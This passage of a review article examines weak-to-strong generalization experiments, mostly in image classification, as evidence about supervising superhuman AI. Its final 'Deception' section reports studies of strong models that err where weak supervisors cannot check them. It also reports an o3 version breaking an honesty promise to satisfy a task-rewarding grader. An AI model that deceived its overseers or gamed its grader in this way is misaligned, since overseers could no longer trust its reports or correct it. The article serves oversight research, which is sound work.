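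Plain finetuning did much better than in the OpenAI paper, where the same two networks gave a PGR of 41.5%. Jeon and colleagues retrained AlexNet's classification layer and searched for the best learning rate and training length. The exact cause is unclear, but training details like these moved the PGR by about 20 points, while the choice of loss moved it by at most 7.

They mainly study what happens when the supervisor labels images unlike the ones it learned from. They compare this to a radiologist who is used to one scanner and has to read images from another. Three datasets have shifts of this kind: iWildCam (animals photographed by automatic cameras in new locations), Camelyon17 (tissue samples from a new hospital) and FMoW (satellite images from a different period). The table shows accuracy in percent.

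| Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet supervisor | 43.83 | 66.90 | 26.18 |
| Plain finetuning | 46.82 | 67.83 | 25.68 |
| Confidence loss | 47.97 | 68.90 | 24.75 |
| AdaptConf | 47.92 | 67.85 | 25.57 |
| RAVEN, three supervisors | 52.79 | 73.67 | 29.46 |
| Ceiling | 94.76 | 97.93 | 59.72 |

AdaptConf's PGR is 6.4% on iWildCam, 2.5% on Camelyon17 and −1.6% on FMoW, where the student scores below its supervisor. Its average of 2.4% is between those of plain finetuning (1.8%) and the confidence loss (2.8%), but these differences are smaller than the spread between runs. On iWildCam, AdaptConf's standard deviation is 7 points. The high ceilings show that the students could have learned these tasks well from correct labels.

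The researchers also tested the vision method, AdaptConf, on language tasks. On Amazon reviews and medical exam questions, it did worse than plain finetuning in all seven comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.8 points. They left it out of their preference experiments because the two models' outputs in those experiments don't match up in the way the method requires.

### When the supervisor is nearly always wrong

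Jeon and colleagues also tested ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and several types of noise. AlexNet learned from clean photographs and then labeled corrupted ones for a DINO ResNet-50. With plain finetuning, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption.

That count comes from averaging two setups. The student fell short on 6 kinds of corruption when the researchers used AlexNet as downloaded, and on 14 when they first retrained AlexNet's classification layer. Four of the 11 averages are within one percentage point of zero, so "no gain" describes them better than "failure". Glass blur is the clearest loss, with a PGR of about −8%.

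In the first setup, the PGR fell from 74% on clean photographs to 44% on photographs with altered color saturation and −1% on photographs with Gaussian noise. The student got 40% of the noisy photographs right when it trained on correct labels, but when it trained on AlexNet's labels it did no better than AlexNet, which got only 5% right.

This limits what we can conclude from the CLIP result. Li and colleagues' PGR rose as the supervisor got worse, but their worst clip-art supervisor was still right half the time. A student may recover much of a wide gap between supervisor and ceiling, or none of it, and the labels must carry enough signal for the student to infer the intended task.

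### Weighting several supervisors

Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and lets the student learn how much to trust each. The supervisors are AlexNets that differ in their random seeds. The student trains on a weighted mixture of their soft labels:

loss = CE(student, θ_1 × label_1 + … + θ_M × label_M), where the weights θ add up to 1

Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so this equals θ_1 × C_1 + … + θ_M × C_M, where C_i is the student's cross-entropy against supervisor i alone. If there are three supervisors and these values are 1.0, 1.4 and 1.6, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to shift weight to the first supervisor, the one the student already agrees with most.

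An untrained classifier agrees with a supervisor only by chance, so agreement would be a poor guide at the start of training. RAVEN therefore begins with "easy" images, on which all the supervisors give the same answer, and keeps the supervisors' weights equal. This phase lasts 10%, 20% or 50% of training, whichever works best on validation data. After that, RAVEN trains on all the images, alternating between updating the student's classifier and updating the weights.

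The student usually ends up giving the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it never sees a correct label. Jeon and colleagues explain this by assuming that the supervisors' combined prediction tends to resemble that of the best supervisor. The method is vulnerable to mistakes that all the supervisors share, because it treats images with unanimous wrong answers as easy, so the student would learn those answers first. The researchers doubt that changing the random seed captures the variety of human annotators.

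RAVEN averages 51.97% on the three shifted datasets, against 46.78% for plain finetuning with one supervisor. More than half of that improvement comes from using three supervisors instead of one, since a simple average of their labels reaches 49.70%. The paper's "55%" improvement is the relative increase in PGR, from 10.4% with the simple average to 16.1% with RAVEN. A version with separate weights for every image did worse, at 50.11%, which the researchers attribute to harder optimization.

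Liu and Alahi's co-supervised learning also uses several weak supervisors, but makes them specialists. On DomainNet, one level of their hierarchy has a supervisor for each of two groups of styles, and the next has one for each style. In the version that Jeon and colleagues adapted, the student learns first from a generalist and then from successively narrower specialists. Where the specialists disagree, the student again uses its own prediction to choose between weak labels, taking the one closest to what it predicted earlier. With seven supervisors, this version had the highest ImageNet score of any method in the comparison, 68.60%, while RAVEN, also with seven, scored 68.35%. RAVEN did better on the shifted datasets, averaging 53.59% compared with 49.51%.

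### Robustness and reuse

A weak supervisor might pass on adversarial robustness as well as accuracy. A model has this robustness if it resists adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a model misclassify them. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SuperAlignment*, find that standard weak-to-strong training typically fails to transfer robustness to a strong image-text model, because it normally includes no adversarial examples. Their unsupervised method changes how much weight the examples get when the strong model learns to match the weak one, and it refines the weak model's guidance. They report that it works across a range of image-text benchmarks. *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) uses the method as a baseline, though it credits a different team.

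This is closer to an alignment question than higher ImageNet accuracy is. Someone supervising a stronger system would want it to learn caution as well as correct answers, but the finding suggests that it won't learn a property the training examples never require.

Park and colleagues use a "weak-to-strong" approach to reduce the cost of finetuning. A team that finetunes a small image-text model for a task may have to repeat the work when a larger model comes out. Their adapter, TransMiter, learns to turn the small model's scores before finetuning into its scores after finetuning. Scores for the same list of classes mean the same thing in any model, so the adapter can correct the larger model's scores too. A single matrix calculation aligns the two models without gradient-based training of the larger one.

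In one test over 11 datasets, a small finetuned CLIP model averaged 79.92% accuracy, and a larger CLIP model averaged 72.54% without finetuning. The larger model reached 82.05% with the adapter and 84.57% when finetuned directly, which gives a PGR of 46%. On a dataset of car models, the transfer took 24 seconds and finetuning took 321. But the team already has correct labels and could use them to finetune the large model with more training time, so a good PGR here is only weak evidence about oversight.

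### Students with little or no pretraining

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues tested how far weak-to-strong gains in language models depend on pretraining. They took 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from successive points in pretraining and trained each on labels from a 1-billion-parameter model of the same family. The tasks were to judge which chatbot replies were more helpful or more harmless.

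The earliest snapshots, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did not outperform their supervisors. Later ones did, and the gains then leveled off and fluctuated. A snapshot's weak-to-strong score correlated strongly with how well a simple linear classifier could read the relevant concept from its internal activity, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness.

To explain this, their theory represents the student and the correct answer as two directions in a high-dimensional space. A random starting direction is almost perpendicular to the correct one, and for sufficiently hard concepts the training signal there is too weak to overcome the noise, even with correct labels. Pretraining starts the student at a smaller angle, so training can move it closer still until the supervisor's systematic errors prevent further progress.

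The theory's assumptions don't describe Guo and colleagues' convolutional students, which had no described pretraining but beat their teachers on CIFAR-100, a result the theory would otherwise rule out. Under the theory, a randomly initialized student cannot learn a hard concept even from ground-truth labels, yet these networks learned CIFAR-100 well from such labels. The experiments also differ, because Yao and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a linear layer on top. A student with poor features therefore could not improve them, whereas the convolutional students could adjust all their layers.

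Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other theoretical work finds weak-to-strong gains without pretraining, from strong regularization or a more capable architecture. They limit their claim to language models. Either of these factors is more likely than pretraining to explain the CIFAR-100 gains.

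## What image classification cannot show about supervising superhuman AI

If weak-to-strong gains in language models depend on pretraining, as Yao and colleagues found, then the contents of the pretraining data matter, and image experiments have an advantage here. Burns and colleagues worry that a superhuman model's most valuable knowledge will be "latent", meaning that the model learned it from raw data or trial and error and never saw a person demonstrate it. The knowledge in their own language models was probably easier to draw out. They tested seven tasks by putting five solved examples in the prompt, without any training. On many of these tasks, this worked about as well as finetuning for the largest models.

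Nobody can prompt a DINO or MAE network for a class name, so those students' gains are better evidence that weak labels can draw out latent knowledge. A little pretraining leakage may remain in Guo and colleagues' MAE runs, because people chose ImageNet's training photographs to fill 1,000 classes. The leakage is much greater with CLIP, because a photograph captioned "my new teapot" is close to a labeled example.

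Image experiments also take little compute. In the AlexNet experiment, the students needed only a linear classifier and at most 20 passes over the data. Quick experiments like this can produce useful findings. Burns and colleagues first saw the benefit of their confidence loss when they trained linear classifiers on frozen language models.

### People's answers set the ceiling

People assigned the ImageNet labels that define the strong ceiling, so a student with a perfect score would only have matched people's answers. If it noticed something the labelers had missed, that would count as a mistake. Guo and colleagues point out that networks passed human accuracy on ImageNet in 2015, but this means only that those networks agreed with the labels more often than a person taking the same test did.

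The weak model stands in for people, so the student only has to surpass the weak model. Most of the OpenAI language tasks have the same ceiling. But this setup also gives researchers the correct answers. Burns and colleagues checked their students against those answers many times while developing their methods, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. They acknowledge that correct answers won't be available for tasks that people can't evaluate.

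EleutherAI, a research group that works on open AI models, ran into the same issue when it repeated the experiment with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The student beat the supervisor on all 21 language datasets where there was room for improvement, but none of the changes to the training helped consistently. The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21, which could be chance (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). Because results varied so much between datasets, the group argued that people would need something more reliable than ordinary human supervision to verify how a superhuman model generalizes. Researchers who run image experiments assume they already have such a check.

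Chess comes closer to the real problem because the best move doesn't depend on what people think. Burns and colleagues finetuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, those rated below cutoffs between 800 and 1300. The ratings reflect how hard people find each puzzle. The finetuned models did well on the average puzzle, but on puzzles rated 2000 or more they did about as well as before finetuning, or slightly worse, even though the training labels had no errors.

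An image dataset could also avoid the human ceiling if its labels came from something other than human judgment of the picture, such as a biopsy taken after a scan. The ceiling therefore applies to datasets like ImageNet and CIFAR-100, not to vision in general.

### A few points of accuracy

In the 15 classification and transfer pairs in "Vision Superalignment", the ceiling, which is the strong model trained on correct labels, is 3.1 to 13.6 percentage points more accurate than the teacher, with a median of 4.8. The OpenAI models differed by a factor of up to ten million in pretraining compute.

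These figures are in different units, and a large difference in compute can produce a small difference in accuracy. They still suggest different analogies, because a supervisor nearly as good as its student is more like a colleague than like a person overseeing a superhuman system.

One answer is that people may only have to cross small gaps. Burns and colleagues assume that the first models able to automate alignment research will be moderately superhuman, and give a gap of at most four orders of magnitude in effective compute as an example. People could also supervise a slightly stronger model, which would supervise the next one, and so on. The researchers tried this on chess puzzles with two intermediate models, and it raised the PGR, especially for the largest students. Preliminary experiments found only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modeling. So a good result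 across one small gap doesn't guarantee that a series of small steps will work across a large one.

Image experiments can also use large gaps. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments with wildlife photographs, the gap was 51 points, and the students recovered very little of it.

### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues found that random errors by the supervisor did little harm, but they also tested errors that the student could reproduce exactly. They took the features a language model had computed for a set of science questions, gave the supervisor only the first few, and gave the student all of them. The student could match the supervisor's answers by ignoring the extra features, and it did not improve much on the supervisor.

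In another test, they started from correct labels and flipped those on the longest questions until there were as many errors as a real weak model makes. Students learned this simple pattern much faster than they learned a weak model's mistakes.

Then they made copying trivial. They added a sentence to each question that gave the weak model's answer and asked what the student thought. The average PGR almost vanished:

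| Training | Original questions | Weak answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The average gain of 0.046 has an uncertainty of 0.108, so it is consistent with no gain, although the confidence loss helped on several tasks.

This test is extreme because no real supervisor would attach its answer to every question. But a model that could predict its supervisor's answers well enough would be in much the same position. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people think and say, because those models learn from human text. They call this difference from their experiments "imitation saliency" and warn that it may make their results too optimistic.

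The warning applies at least as strongly to images. A DINO network's pretraining contained no record of AlexNet's outputs, so the network had no ready-made way to predict them. Image experiments remove one source of optimism, pretraining leakage, but not this one.

### Misleading backgrounds

Images are well suited to studying a common source of systematic error, spurious correlations, which are features that accompany a label without determining it. For example, a classifier that has mostly seen cows in pastures may learn to recognize the grass instead of the cow. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, tested how such errors pass from teacher to student on four datasets.

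| Dataset | What usually goes together | Images that break the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds with water, landbirds with land | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Young faces with women, old faces with men | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Objects with a background typical of their class | 0% |
| BG-COCO | Cats with indoor scenes, dogs with outdoor scenes | 5% |

The last column gives the minority share in the original training data. Liu and colleagues varied this share separately for the teacher's labeled images and the student's unlabeled ones.

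They first worked out what to expect in a simplified regression problem. Call the minority shares m_T in the teacher's data, m_S in the student's data and m_test in the test data. If the two models represent the misleading feature in unrelated ways, and the student has plenty of images, their errors are proportional to:

teacher: 1 + k + s × (m_test − m_T)²

student: 1 + s × (m_S − m_T)²

Here k is the number of dimensions the teacher uses for the misleading feature, and s measures how far apart the majority and minority lie in those dimensions. When m_S equals m_T, the student's last term disappears and the student always beats the teacher. But suppose the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test. The squared differences are then 0.01 for the teacher and 0.09 for the student. The student does worse than the teacher whenever 0.08 × s is greater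 than k, and more weak labels can't remove this disadvantage.

The image experiments mostly agreed. The researchers made ten teacher-student pairs from five pretrained networks and trained only the final classifiers. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, adding minority images to the student's data increased the student's gain over the teacher in 36 of 40 combinations of pair and dataset. When the teacher had learned from the original skewed data, raising the minority share of the student's data to one half reduced the gain in 32 of 40.

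That second result is surprising, because balanced data is a standard remedy for this problem. The likely reason is that the biased teacher supplied the labels, so more minority images meant more images that the teacher tended to mislabel in a consistent way.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to train the student as usual, keep the images on which it is most confident, and train it again on those with a different loss:

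loss = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label. With q close to 0, this is ordinary cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. With q = 0.7, it can't exceed about 1.43, so a wrong label that the student firmly rejects has less influence.

The second round of training improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, the mean relative improvement over plain weak-to-strong training was 6.3% with a balanced teacher and 7.7% with a biased one. With Burns and colleagues' confidence loss, the improvements work out to about 1.1% and 1.8%.

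With a biased teacher, the images that the student was confident about came almost entirely from the majority. The method therefore works partly by dropping images that the teacher is likely to mislabel. Nobody has to mark those images, which matters because people supervising a superhuman system wouldn't know their own blind spots. These datasets can't settle whether those blind spots would be as simple as being misled by a lake behind a bird.

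### Honesty is not one of the classes

Guo and colleagues chose classification because it allows a "controlled yet comprehensive" test, and they hope the findings will extend to more complex vision tasks. To apply to superalignment, the findings would have to extend further, from naming what is in a picture to being honest or doing what someone intends.

Having a fixed list of answers isn't what limits image classification as a test of supervising superhuman AI, because many safety questions also have a yes-or-no form. Burns and colleagues suggest asking a superhuman model whether a statement is true, whether a piece of code has a backdoor, or whether an action would endanger lives. If the model answered reliably, developers could use its answers to train other systems.

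Deciding what counts as a correct answer is harder for honesty than for image classification, where people broadly agree about what a teapot is. Burns et al. define honesty as reporting what the model believes, and a dataset of true and false statements doesn't record those beliefs. A model could score perfectly on such a dataset by saying what it expects people to accept.

With preferences, it isn't clear that the student should go beyond its supervisor. If a label expresses what someone wants, then a student that copies it has learned what that person wants, and a low PGR on reward modeling could seem desirable. Burns and colleagues consider a different case, in which people know what outcome they want but can't tell which action would bring it about. People might then do better to tell the model the goal instead of labeling actions. But they would still have to know whether a model that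 follows instructions on tasks they can check also follows them on tasks they can't, which is again a question about generalization. Image labels don't help here, because with a photograph of a teapot there is no difference between the label the supervisor wants and the correct one.

Open-ended output raises a more practical difficulty. Jeon and colleagues had a language model of 0.5 billion parameters judge which of two replies was better, and used its judgments to train a model of 7 billion parameters to write replies. Because one model compares finished replies and the other writes text, they share no set of classes. Neither AdaptConf nor the original confidence loss could be used here, since both mix the two models' predictions over the same classes.

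Their own method, RAVEN, did carry over after they rewrote its objective for preferences, and they report a 33% improvement over the best alternative. Weak-to-strong training can therefore work on open-ended text, but the method from the vision paper must be redesigned before it can be used there.

### Deception

Burns and colleagues list the assumptions behind their alignment plan, which they say don't necessarily hold. One is that the abilities drawn out by weak labels will survive optimization, for example when another model trains to score well on them. Image research can test a version of this assumption, and Dong and colleagues found that adversarial robustness usually fails to transfer, which is a reason to doubt it.

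Another assumption is that pretrained models will be highly capable without having long-term goals, and so won't deceive the people training them. If so, weak labels only have to draw out knowledge that the model has no reason to hide. These experiments can't test this assumption, because the image classifiers map a picture to a label and have no incentive to behave differently when the supervisor can't check.

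Language models allow at least a partial test. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) had weak models teach stronger ones to prefer harmless replies while a second objective conflicted with this goal. In one version, the student was directly rewarded for harmful predictions, and in another it also trained on examples of helpfulness. The paper's "deception score" is based on the cases that the student got right without the conflict but wrong with it. It is the share of these cases that the strong model knew and the weak one didn't, where knowing means being more than 75% confident.

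Such cases appeared in almost all the experiments, and the score rose with the gap between the models. Using an intermediate model lowered the score somewhat. "Deception" is a strong word, because the score measures where the errors fall, not why they occur. As the student becomes more capable, it can also handle more cases that its supervisor can't, so errors scattered at random would raise the score too. Even unintended errors of this kind are dangerous, because a weak supervisor can't catch them.

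Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training, without safety training. It broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when they had taught it that its grader rewarded finishing the task, but 9% of the time when they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The assumption in the OpenAI paper covers models before reinforcement learning, and o3 had already been through a lot of it.
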